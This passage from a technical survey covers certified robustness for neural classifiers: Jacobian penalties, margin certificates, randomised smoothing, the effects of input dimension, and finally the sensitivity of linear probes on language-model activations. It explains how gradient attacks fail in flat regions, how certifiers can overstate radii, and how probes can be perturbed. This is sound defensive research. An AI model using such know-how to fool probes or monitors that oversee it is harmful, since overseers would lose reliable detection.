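| Blocked areas | 95.2 | 95.0 | 95.7 |
| Erased areas | 96.4 | 95.6 | 96.9 |
| Average | 80.6 | 80.8 | 82.5 |

RobustVLA's average gain over RIPT-VLA is 1.7 percentage points, mostly from shifted and rotated images. These changes are large, with rotations of up to 30 degrees, so a penalty on infinitesimal changes does not directly address them. RobustVLA also trains on disturbed observations and has a second penalty that discourages abrupt changes in behaviour between updates. Removing either penalty lowered the success rate in a test with rotated images and noisy movements, but the table cannot show how much of the gain comes from the Jacobian term.

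Zhang and colleagues support the method with an upper bound on the reward a policy loses because of noisy observations. The bound is proportional to the policy's sensitivity but also contains the factor L^H, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the robot's environment and H is the number of steps. With L = 1.1 and 100 steps, this factor is about 13,800, so the bound has the same weakness as a product over layers. The bound also assumes a limit on the sensitivity at every observation, whereas training only lowers a clamped average over the observations it samples.

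On tests that combined rotated images with noisy movements, RobustVLA succeeded in 78.7% of attempts and RIPT-VLA in 78.2%. A version that adjusted the noise during training according to the policy's success rate reached 82.1%. In this test, the noise schedule made a bigger difference than the two penalties did.

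## What local invariance guarantees

The penalties described so far lower a network's sensitivity at the inputs where training computes them. Someone who relies on a classifier usually wants to know whether a small change to a particular input could alter the decision. Answering this requires the margin at that input and an upper limit on the sensitivity throughout a neighbourhood of it.

### The margin certificate

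Let f(x) be a single score whose sign decides the class, and let m = |f(x)| be its margin. Suppose that for every input x′ within a distance R of x,

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L × ‖x′ − x‖.

Then the decision stays the same for every perturbation δ that is shorter than m/L and no longer than R. The proof takes two lines:

1. |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖ < L × m/L = m.
2. A score at distance m from zero can't reach zero by moving less than m, so its sign stays the same.

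With a margin of m = 2 and a steepness limit of L = 4, the certified radius is 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.4 moves the score by at most 1.6, which leaves a margin of at least 0.4. If the limit holds only within a distance R = 0.3 of the input, the certified radius is 0.3, because the function may be much steeper beyond that distance.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a guarantee of this kind for individual inputs and left the choice of R open. A larger R covers larger perturbations, but the neighbourhood then usually contains steeper places, so L rises too. Suppose m = 1 and L = 1 + 10R. With R = 0.1, m/L is 0.5, but the certificate reaches only 0.1, the edge of the neighbourhood. With R = 1, L is 11 and the certificate shrinks to 0.09. The certificate is largest at R ≈ 0.27, where R and m/L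 are equal. In their experiments, local limits on steepness were up to eight times smaller than limits covering all inputs.

With more than two classes, the margin is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. If the vector of all scores has Lipschitz constant L, the margin can shrink by up to √2 × L per unit of distance, since one score can fall while the other rises. The certified radius is therefore the margin divided by √2 × L.

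*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the role of the Lipschitz constant L with one photograph from CIFAR-10. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but this fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L of at most 1 had a margin of only 0.34 for the same photograph, yet its certified radius was about 0.24. A large margin is therefore not evidence of robustness unless the network's sensitivity is also limited.

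The certificate also guarantees only that predictions are stable, not that they are correct. As Brau and colleagues point out, a classifier that is confidently wrong about an input will stay wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. If a bank's classifier labels a fraudulent message as legitimate with a large margin, the certificate guarantees that it will label slightly altered versions the same way.

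### A small slope at the training points

A Jacobian penalty provides the slope at the training examples, which cannot replace L. Take the function

f(x) = sigmoid(40(x − 0.5))

with one training point at x = 0, where the target is 0, and one at x = 1, where the target is 1. The class changes where f(x) crosses 0.5. The slope is 40 × f(x) × (1 − f(x)), which is about 8 × 10⁻⁸, or roughly 10⁻⁷, at both training points. At x = 0.5 it is 40 × 0.25 = 10. The average squared slope over the training points is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the Jacobian penalty is practically zero.

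The margin at x = 0 is 0.5. Dividing it by the slope at that point gives a radius of six million, but a step of 0.5 already reaches the threshold. Dividing by the steepest slope, 10, gives a valid but cautious radius of 0.05. Bounding the slope locally gives a much larger valid radius. The slope stays below about 1.2 up to x = 0.41, which is enough to certify a radius of 0.41.

In this example the threshold is at least halfway between the training points, where it should be. Nothing in the penalty keeps it there, as a comparison with other functions shows:

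| Function | Slope at x = 0 | Steepest slope | Distance from x = 0 to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| sigmoid(40(x − 0.5)) | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 10 | 0.5 |
| sigmoid(100(x − 0.5)) | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 25 | 0.5 |
| sigmoid(2000(x − 0.02)) | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 500 | 0.02 |

All four functions fit both training points exactly or almost exactly. The last one has a negligible penalty even though it changes class only 0.02 away from a training point. The straight line f(x) = x has by far the highest penalty, but it has the smallest possible Lipschitz constant, because a function that rises by 1 over a distance of 1 must have a slope of at least 1 somewhere. Its global certificate is 0.5, which is equal to the true distance to the threshold and ten times that of the first sigmoid.

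Some robust classifiers are not flat near the data. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, whose score equals the distance to the decision boundary. The gradient of this score has norm 1 almost everywhere, and the margin is the certified radius.

A penalty can still make certificates larger. Hein and Andriushchenko penalised the differences between the gradients of the class scores and report larger certified radii with little or no loss of accuracy. The guarantee came from the upper bound they calculated over each neighbourhood, and the penalty helped training find a network for which that bound was small.

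### Flat gradients and failed attacks

Without a certificate, developers usually test robustness by attacking the network. The common attacks follow the gradient, so they can fail in a flat region even when the decision boundary is close.

The function sigmoid(2000(x − 0.02)) is nearly flat at x = 0, so an attack that moves the input by the gradient times a step size of 1 travels only about 10⁻¹¹ in a thousand steps. The class doesn't change, and the tester records the input as robust. Yet Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 crosses the threshold at x = 0.02 in 2.3% of draws. A working search for the worst case should never miss a class change that random noise finds, so the search has failed here.

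Many attacks avoid tiny steps by using only the sign of the gradient and moving a fixed distance. With steps of 0.01, such an attack crosses the threshold on the third step. But it fails if the computed gradient is exactly zero. At x = 1, f(x) = sigmoid(40(x − 0.5)) is 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, which rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The computed slope, 40 × f(x) × (1 − f(x)), is then zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. The raw score inside the sigmoid, 40(x − 0.5), has a slope of 40 everywhere, so an attack on that score crosses the threshold easily.

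Test results for networks with a sensitivity penalty need particular care, because the penalty shrinks the gradients that gradient attacks use. A tester can attack the raw scores, start from random points around the input, or use attacks that only need the network's outputs. The tester can also try adversarial examples made for a similar network without the penalty. An attack has probably failed for technical reasons if random noise of the same size causes more errors than the attack does, or if the attack still fails when perturbations can be any size.

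Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which researchers show that a new defence withstands known attacks, and stronger or better-tuned attacks later weaken it. A certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, however it is found, whereas a failed attack shows only that one search found nothing.

### Rescaling the representation

A network can also lower a Jacobian penalty by rescaling its representation, as an autoencoder without tied weights can. If a later layer or a probe computes the score w·f(x) + b from a representation f(x), halving f(x) and doubling w cuts the penalty to a quarter. Repeating this ten times divides the penalty by about a million but leaves every decision, margin and certified radius unchanged.

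If nothing opposes this rescaling, the training loss has no minimum, since rescaling further always lowers it a little. In a ReLU network, the same rescaling is possible between any two neighbouring layers, because halving a ReLU unit's input halves its output, and doubling the next layer's weights compensates.

The margin certificate is immune, because the scale cancels. A score with m = 2 and L = 4 has a radius of 0.5, and so does half that score, with m = 1 and L = 2. A penalty needs a normalisation to achieve the same. There are several options:

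- **Limit the weights that read the representation.** If w must have length 1, shrinking f(x) also shrinks the differences between scores, and the error on the task rises. Limiting the spectral norms of all later layers has a similar effect. In a contractive autoencoder, the tied weights do this job.
- **Standardise the representation.** The engineer subtracts each number's mean over the training examples, divides by its standard deviation, and computes the Jacobian of the result. Halving the original representation then makes no difference.
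- **Use a relative penalty.** Dividing the squared Jacobian norm by the average squared distance between the representations of different examples also cancels the scale.
- **Fix the target**, as activation consistency training does.

Dividing each representation by its own length still lets the encoder reduce sensitivity without discarding information. Suppose the useful part of the representation is a single number h between 0 and 1. The encoder can output the pair (100, h), whose length is about 100. Division turns this into roughly (1, h/100), so the sensitivity falls by a factor of 100, but a later layer can recover h by multiplying the second number by 100. Standardising over the training examples prevents this, because subtracting the mean removes the constant.

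Ordinary weight decay on w also helps to some extent. At a single input, the two penalties are λ‖J‖² + μ‖w‖², where μ is the strength of the weight decay. Multiplying f by c and dividing w by c turns this into λc²‖J‖² + μ‖w‖²/c². The sum is smallest when both terms are equal, where it is 2√(λμ) × ‖J‖ × ‖w‖. Rescaling cannot change the product ‖J‖ × ‖w‖, which is an upper limit on the slope of the score at that input. If training finds the best scale, the two penalties together therefore penalise this upper limit.

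### Excessive invariance

Normalisation does not prevent a network from becoming invariant to differences that change the class. Suppose two inputs at distance d belong to different classes. If the classifier gets both right, their certified radii cannot add up to more than d, because the classifier would then have to assign both classes to any input inside both neighbourhoods. If the certified radius around either input is larger than d, the classifier assigns both inputs the same class and so misclassifies at least one of them.

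Networks can ignore important differences even without a sensitivity penalty. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that they could run backwards. It turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers. The first few are the class scores, and the decision uses only those. To test what the scores leave out, they combined the class scores from one image with all the other numbers from a second image, then ran the network backwards to obtain a new image.

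The new images looked like the second image but had the class scores of the first. On ImageNet, all 1,000 class scores stayed the same while the visible object changed completely. The network classified reasonably well, with an error of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for the standard ResNet18. An ordinary network can't be run backwards, so for the much deeper ResNet152 the researchers used gradients to search for images with matching scores. They found the same failure, though the scores matched only approximately.

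Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but does not encourage it to use more features once a few are enough. They tested this by adding an easy clue to MNIST. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the edge of each training image revealed the digit, and the test images lacked this pixel. In another, each digit had its own type of background texture during training, and the test images had randomly assigned textures.

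| Network | Error without the pixel clue | Error with random textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary loss | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, ordinary loss | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, modified loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

All three networks made almost no errors on images with the clues intact. The modified loss trains a second classifier to predict the digit from the numbers outside the class scores, and trains the network to prevent this. It helped considerably, but a 35% error on digits is still very poor.

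These experiments place no limit on how much the image changes. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes that alter an image's meaning, and asked whether training for robustness makes networks miss them. For each of 100 handwritten digits, they searched the training set for the nearest image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations. They then made the original more like that image, within a fixed limit. For instance, changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. They also altered 50 digits by hand, and asked 40 people to label the results.

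On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, when each pixel could change by up to 0.4, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of those altered by hand. The researchers then tested the networks on only the images whose label had changed. At a limit of 0.3, an ordinary network's answers matched the new human labels for 33% of the automatically altered images, while a network adversarially trained against perturbations of that size matched none. The samples are small, but networks trained to resist larger perturbations consistently missed more real changes of digit.

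The certified network is the clearest case. It came with a proof that, for at least 87% of the test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could make the prediction wrong. On the 100 examples altered automatically, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the examples altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof was correct, but it assumed that such changes never alter the digit.

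Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal this because MNIST digits are clean and centred, so the test set contains almost no ambiguous cases. Crude features can also predict the label well in such data. Tramèr and colleagues mention that the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well in MNIST, though presumably not in handwriting generally. Training with shifted and rotated digits made robust networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an ordinary network.

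A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one is unattainable in practice. It would have to place every input closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could classify new inputs by their nearest labelled neighbour.

Their result applies to a network's final decision. Earlier research they cite found that robust networks are less likely than ordinary ones to give very similar raw scores to images of different classes. A network's decision may therefore be too invariant even though its inner layers still distinguish the inputs. For a probe, the relevant test is whether pairs of inputs that differ in the property of interest have clearly different activations at the layer it reads.

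### Randomised smoothing

The margin certificate needs a limit L that is often hard to calculate for a deep network. Randomised smoothing avoids this by replacing the classifier with a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use the following procedure:

1. Choose a noise level σ and classify a small number of noisy copies of x, for example 100. The most frequent class is the candidate.
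2. Classify a much larger number of new noisy copies, for example 100,000, and count how often the candidate wins.
3. From this count, calculate a lower confidence limit p for the probability that a noisy copy belongs to the candidate class.
4. If p is above 0.5, return the class with the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, so a standard Gaussian variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. The estimate of p uses new copies because reusing those that selected the candidate would bias it upwards.

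To derive the radius, Cohen and colleagues ask which original classifier would lose the most votes when the input moves by δ. Among all classifiers that give the candidate class a share p at x, the worst has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the share after the move is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves the candidate with at least 91% of the votes, and one of length 1 leaves at least 63%. At length 1.16, the worst case is a tie. Without further information about the original classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius.

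The result is also a margin certificate. If p(x) is the exact share of votes at x, the score Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however erratic the original classifier is. Dividing the score's margin from zero by 1/σ gives the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p(x)).

Smoothing detects the boundary that the derivative missed. If a classifier changes its decision at x = 0.02 and σ is 0.5, then 51.6% of the noisy copies of x = 0 fall on the correct side. The formula gives a radius of 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, which is the distance to the boundary. The certified radius is smaller when the percentage is estimated from a finite sample, typically about 0.014 with 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence.

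#### Why the certificate applies only to the vote

The original classifier can have a much smaller radius than the vote. Suppose it wrongly returns class B for numbers between 0.01 and 0.02, and returns class A for all others. With σ = 0.5, only 0.8% of the noisy copies of x = 0 fall in that interval, so p is 0.992 and the certified radius is about 1.2. Class B never wins the vote, but the original classifier still makes those errors, and its answer changes after a step of just over 0.01 from x = 0.

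For a linear classifier with two classes, the vote over noisy copies of an input always agrees with the original classifier, and the certified radius is the exact distance to the decision boundary. For other classifiers, the guarantee requires taking this vote for every input at deployment, so training a network with noise and then running it once on each clean input gives no certificate.

Voting is slow. In the 2019 experiments, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Predicting without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of photographs, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can also push the vote close to a tie and make the classifier abstain, even inside the certified radius. A bank that screens messages by voting would need a rule for abstentions, such as passing the message to a person.

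The certificate is probabilistic as well. Cohen and colleagues accepted a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies belong to the same class, the confidence limit p is 0.99993, which certifies at most 3.8σ. A higher σ allows larger radii, but more noise also hides more of the image:

| Radius | Noise level σ | Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Ordinary accuracy |
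|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with at least the stated radius. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel value from black to white, or 100 pixel values by 10% of the full range each.

### Certified robustness in 2026

Randomised smoothing and networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit remain the two leading approaches for perturbations measured by Euclidean length, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). Lipschitz networks need only one forward pass and their guarantee involves no sampling error, but they have had low accuracy on large datasets.

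*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) improved this with networks of one to two billion parameters. The networks' weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve the length of every vector and keep the product of layer limits at 1 without shrinking the signal. The networks exchange information between neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some activations sideways, which also preserves length.

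| Dataset | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, separate network | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The previous best Lipschitz network in their comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2% on ImageNet at radius 1, so 22.4% is a considerable advance. It is still below the 37% that smoothing reached in 2019, although that figure comes from 500 images and smoothing's guarantees have a small chance of error. The smaller radius, 36/255 or about 0.14, allows each of 100 pixel values to change by only 1.4% of the full range. Even at this radius, the larger ImageNet network gives a correct and certified answer for fewer than half of the photographs.

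A certificate also depends on the program that calculates it. Power iteration approaches the true spectral norm from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. If each of 20 layers has a true norm of 1 but the program computes 0.95, the radius comes out almost three times too large. Methods that approach the norm from above avoid this error. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in a published certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but the researchers found more adversarial examples within that distance than the certificate allowed.

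The guarantees are much weaker for language models. LipNeXt does not use attention, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Gaussian smoothing can treat a transformer as a black box, but adding noise to the embeddings certifies robustness only within a distance in embedding space, which guarantees little about robustness to typing errors.

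Abad Rocamora and colleagues, whose work Brau and colleagues summarise, instead bound each layer's sensitivity to insertions, deletions and replacements in the text. One forward pass then gives a radius, measured in edits. The guarantee applies to text that someone could send, but even a radius of one character covers the change from "now approved" to "not approved".

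## Why the number of dimensions matters

Adding random noise to an input and counting how often the decision changes is much easier than calculating a certificate. But when the input has many dimensions, this test reveals little about worst-case perturbations, as the simple case of a linear score shows.

### The √d ratio

Take the score w·x, where x has d numbers, and add Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

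1. The squared length of δ is a sum of d terms that average σ² each, so the noise has a length of about σ√d. For large d, nearly every draw is close to this length.
2. The noise changes the score by w·δ, the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. These products have random signs and largely cancel. The sum has mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖.
3. A perturbation of the same length that points along w changes the score by σ√d × ‖w‖, because all the products have the same sign.

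The worst-case change is therefore √d times the typical change. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, an activation vector has 4,096 numbers, so the ratio for a linear probe is 64. The ratio is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 numbers) and 388 for an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours.

Suppose a probe's margin is 6σ‖w‖. Noise changes the label about once in a billion draws, but a perturbation along w needs a length of only slightly more than 6σ to change it, which is less than a tenth of the noise's length of 64σ. To withstand every perturbation as long as the noise, a probe would need a margin of more than 64σ‖w‖. Noise would then change the label with a probability below 10⁻⁸⁹⁰. A test with 10,000 draws would almost certainly produce no errors for either probe, so it can't distinguish them.

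### Curved boundaries and partly random perturbations

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the ratio to neural networks. They compared the shortest distance from an input to the decision boundary with the distance in a random direction. For a linear score with margin m, the shortest distance is m/‖w‖, and the distance along a random unit vector v is m/|w·v|. Since |w·v| is typically about ‖w‖/√d, the second distance is about √d times the first.

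An attacker may be able to choose a perturbation freely, but only within k randomly selected dimensions. The part of w in those dimensions has a length of about √(k/d) × ‖w‖, so the attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/k) times as long as the shortest one possible with all d dimensions. With control of 41 of 4,096 dimensions, or 1%, this factor is about 10, compared with about 64 for random noise.

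For a network, the proof requires a nearly flat decision boundary. With one random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the boundary's radius of curvature must be more than 20,000 times its distance from the input. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure the curvature directly, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which looked nearly flat except where several classes meet. They also tested the √(d/k) formula on four image classifiers, with k as low as 1% of d. The average distances were within 10% of the prediction.

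*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) finds the same √d factor for uniform noise and linear classifiers when the weight vector is chosen at random. Ordinary input changes may satisfy neither assumption. A typing error can shift a model's activations mostly along a few directions, so its effect on a probe has to be measured.

### Consequences for Jacobian penalties

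A Jacobian penalty adds up the squared sensitivities in all directions, so thousands of slightly sensitive directions can outweigh one that is very sensitive. Suppose an encoder with 4,096 inputs has one singular value of 1 and 4,095 of 0.1. The squared Frobenius norm is 1 + 40.95 = 41.95. Halving the small singular values lowers it by 73% without changing the worst-case sensitivity, while reducing the large one to zero lowers it by only 2%. Training pushes hardest on the largest singular value, since the derivative of s² is 2s, but the task may depend on that direction. A large fall in the penalty is therefore not evidence that the worst case has improved.

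With a single output, the Frobenius and spectral norms of the Jacobian are equal, so an exact Jacobian penalty limits the worst case at the training examples. A consistency penalty based on noise is much weaker because little of the noise lies along w. With 4,096 dimensions, its weight must be 4,096 times larger to have the same effect on w as a penalty based on worst-case perturbations of the same length.

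The penalty can still help when the data is low-dimensional. Suppose all real inputs lie in a 16-dimensional subspace of the 4,096 dimensions. The weight vector w has a part inside this subspace and a part perpendicular to it. The second part doesn't affect the score of any real input, but an attacker can use it. Gradient descent on the task error alone leaves this part at its random starting value, because every update to w is a combination of training inputs.

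If the weights have similar sizes in all directions, the part of w inside the subspace is only √(16/4,096) = 1/16 as long as w. A Jacobian penalty can remove the part outside it without affecting accuracy, which makes the worst-case sensitivity 16 times smaller. An attacker then has to change the input in directions in which real inputs also vary. The contractive autoencoder depends on the same effect, which offers much less protection if the data vary in thousands of directions.

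*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) supports this explanation with a controlled experiment on artificial images. Its classifiers had enough training examples to approximate unlimited data. Ordinary adversarial examples still occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Allowing only perturbations along the surface of the data reduced the errors by 90%. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect, and the remaining errors tended to lie near the true border between the classes. With real photographs or text, nobody knows the exact surface and training data are limited, so the benefit may be smaller.

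### Vulnerability and image size

The theory in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) also relies on the random starting weights. Engineers usually give a unit with d inputs random weights of typical size 1/√d, which keeps the signal from growing or vanishing as it passes through the layers. If an attacker changes every input by ε, with the same sign as its weight, the output changes by ε × Σ|wᵢ|, which is about 0.8 × ε√d for Gaussian weights. Changes of ε with random signs typically move the output by only about ε. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples d and so doubles the attacker's effect.

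Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same growth with √d occurs in deep ReLU networks, both fully connected and convolutional. Their main assumptions are

- independent random weights in different layers, with the usual starting variance,
- ReLU units that block half of their inputs, regardless of the weights,
- statistically equivalent connections from every pixel to the output.

These assumptions describe networks before training, and the theorems do not cover residual connections, which transformers use. The predicted growth in vulnerability also depends on how the attacker's limit scales with the input dimension d. The Euclidean length of the gradient of a class score does not grow with d, but vulnerability does, because an attacker who may change every pixel by ε can make a perturbation of length ε√d. If the perturbation's Euclidean length is fixed, the theory predicts no growth.

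To see what happens after training, the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained similar convolutional networks on each size. Accuracy did not depend on the size, but the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d, which is eight times larger for the largest images than for the smallest. Adversarial training weakened this growth and eventually stopped it, though accuracy began to fall at about that point. The result fits the explanation from low-dimensional data. Copied pixels add input dimensions but no new variation, so a regulariser can remove most of the additional sensitivity with little loss of accuracy.

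In experiments at the original image size, penalising the loss gradient gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as adversarial training. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range. In the comparison of image sizes, however, gradients shrank on the training images as training continued but grew on the test images, and this gap also widened with √d. A low penalty on the training set can therefore understate the network's sensitivity to new inputs.

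Researchers still disagree about whether the effect comes mainly from the geometry of the data or from the networks. Some theories attribute it to the data, because if a class spreads out evenly through a high-dimensional space, almost every input lies close to any sizeable region of errors. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that images do not spread out in this way. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) confirms that real image classes are more concentrated than these theories usually assume, but its experiments with many image sizes and architectures still identify high input dimension as a fundamental factor.

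### Errors in noise and nearby worst-case errors

The √d ratio seems to argue against training with random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give a reason to use it anyway. If a linear classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an input wrong, and μ is below one half, the distance from the clean input to the nearest error is exactly

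−σΦ⁻¹(μ).

This is the certified radius from randomised smoothing with p = 1 − μ. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies an error at a distance of 0.23. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a length of about 5.5, so the nearest error is less than a twentieth as far away as a typical noisy copy.

Reducing the error rate under noise increases the distance, but slowly. The last column applies to 4,096 dimensions.

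| Error rate under noise | Distance to the nearest error | Share of the noise's length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 3.6% |
| 0.01% | 3.72σ | 5.8% |
| One in a million | 4.75σ | 7.4% |
| One in a billion | 6.00σ | 9.4% |

Ford and colleagues checked the formula on neural networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then used an adversarial attack to search for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the linear prediction, so adversarial examples were about as near as the error rate in noise suggested.

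The prediction can be badly wrong for a single image. At σ = 0.08, a network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But another attack caused the network to classify the image as an indri, a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. A class that rarely or never appears in a noise test may still be very close to the image.

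The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies a bound for every classifier, however curved its boundary. If the error rate under noise is μ, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Keeping most noisy copies far from errors therefore requires a very low error rate under noise. The bound applies to the noisy copies and does not limit the distance from the clean input to the nearest error.

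In the experiments, training with Gaussian noise moderately improved resistance to worst-case perturbations. Adversarial training improved it more and also reduced errors on noisy images, but neither method solves the problem. After training with noise at σ = 0.15, a CIFAR-10 network classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images. One adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations but did not get better at classifying noisy images, so the two abilities do not improve together in every network.

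Gaussian noise also differs from other everyday disturbances. A noise-trained ImageNet network correctly classified 57% of images with strong Gaussian noise, but only 10% of the same noisy images after JPEG compression, a change people can hardly see. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 55% of images with severely altered contrast, compared with 85% for an ordinary network.

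### Limits of randomised smoothing

Gaussian smoothing certifies a Euclidean radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), a formula that does not contain the number of input dimensions, d. Many attacks instead limit the largest change to any one input number (the ℓ∞ norm). If every number can change by up to ε, the perturbation can have a Euclidean length of ε√d, so a certified radius R guarantees robustness only up to ε = R/√d. For an ImageNet photograph, a radius of 1 gives ε = 1/388, or about two thirds of one step on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

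*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that another kind of noise can't do much better if it is independent, symmetric and identically distributed across coordinates. The proof uses a classifier that compares the sum of all d inputs with a threshold. Noise typically moves the sum by about σ√d, but adding ε to every input moves it by dε, so a change of order σ/√d per input can reverse the vote.

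With two classes, 3,072 inputs, σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 99%, Gaussian smoothing certifies changes of up to about 5 brightness steps in each input. According to the bound, no noise of this type can certify more than about 16 steps.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) gives a lower bound on the noise needed to certify a fixed change per pixel for every possible classifier. In at least 99% of the pixels, the noise variance must grow at least in proportion to the number of dimensions, d. The bound holds for any noise distribution, including noise that is correlated between pixels. With Gaussian noise and a vote share of 99%, certifying a change of 8 brightness steps per pixel on an ImageNet photograph requires a standard deviation of 5.2 times the full brightness range.

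Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually drown out the information in large images, but this need not happen if the additional pixels are redundant. When every pixel has 64 copies, averaging them makes the noise eight times smaller, so a classifier can tolerate eight times as much noise in each copy. This eightfold increase in σ exactly offsets the eightfold increase in √d. Real photographs lie somewhere between this case and one in which every pixel carries new information.

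The limits apply to ℓₚ norms, (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p above 2, up to the largest-coordinate norm (p = ∞). They do not rule out constant noise for the Euclidean norm (p = 2) or the sum of absolute changes (p = 1). Laplace noise works for p = 1, and discrete noise can certify robustness to a limited number of changed inputs.

The certified radius for these norms still depends on the type of noise. Kumar and colleagues show that uniform noise with σ = 0.5 in each of 3,072 dimensions cannot certify a Euclidean radius above 0.031, whereas Gaussian noise certifies a radius of 1.16 when the vote share is 99%.

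*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes an upper limit on the Euclidean radius that, for Gaussian noise, is usually about 5σ in any dimension, so it does not contradict the result for the Euclidean norm. The limit contains the factor 5/√d, but this multiplies a length that depends on the noise and is usually about σ√d for Gaussian noise.

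Both theorems concern guarantees that must hold for every possible classifier, so later methods can use information that the theorems exclude. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) smooths in a low-dimensional space, after removing features that vary little in the data but that an attacker could exploit. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a certified radius that accounts for the original classifier's Lipschitz constant. This requires a useful bound on that constant, which is hard to obtain for a transformer.

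## Probes on language-model activations

A linear probe's robustness to noise depends on how changes in the text alter the language model's activations, and on how much weight the probe gives to the activations that change.

### From the input to the score

Let x be the embeddings of all the tokens in a message and f(x) the activation vector at the readout position. The probe's score is

s(x) = w·f(x) + b.

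By the chain rule, the derivative of the score with respect to the input number xⱼ is the sum of wᵢ × ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ over all activations i. This is the j-th entry of J_fᵀw, where J_f is the Jacobian of f. The sensitivity of the score at x is therefore

‖J_fᵀw‖.

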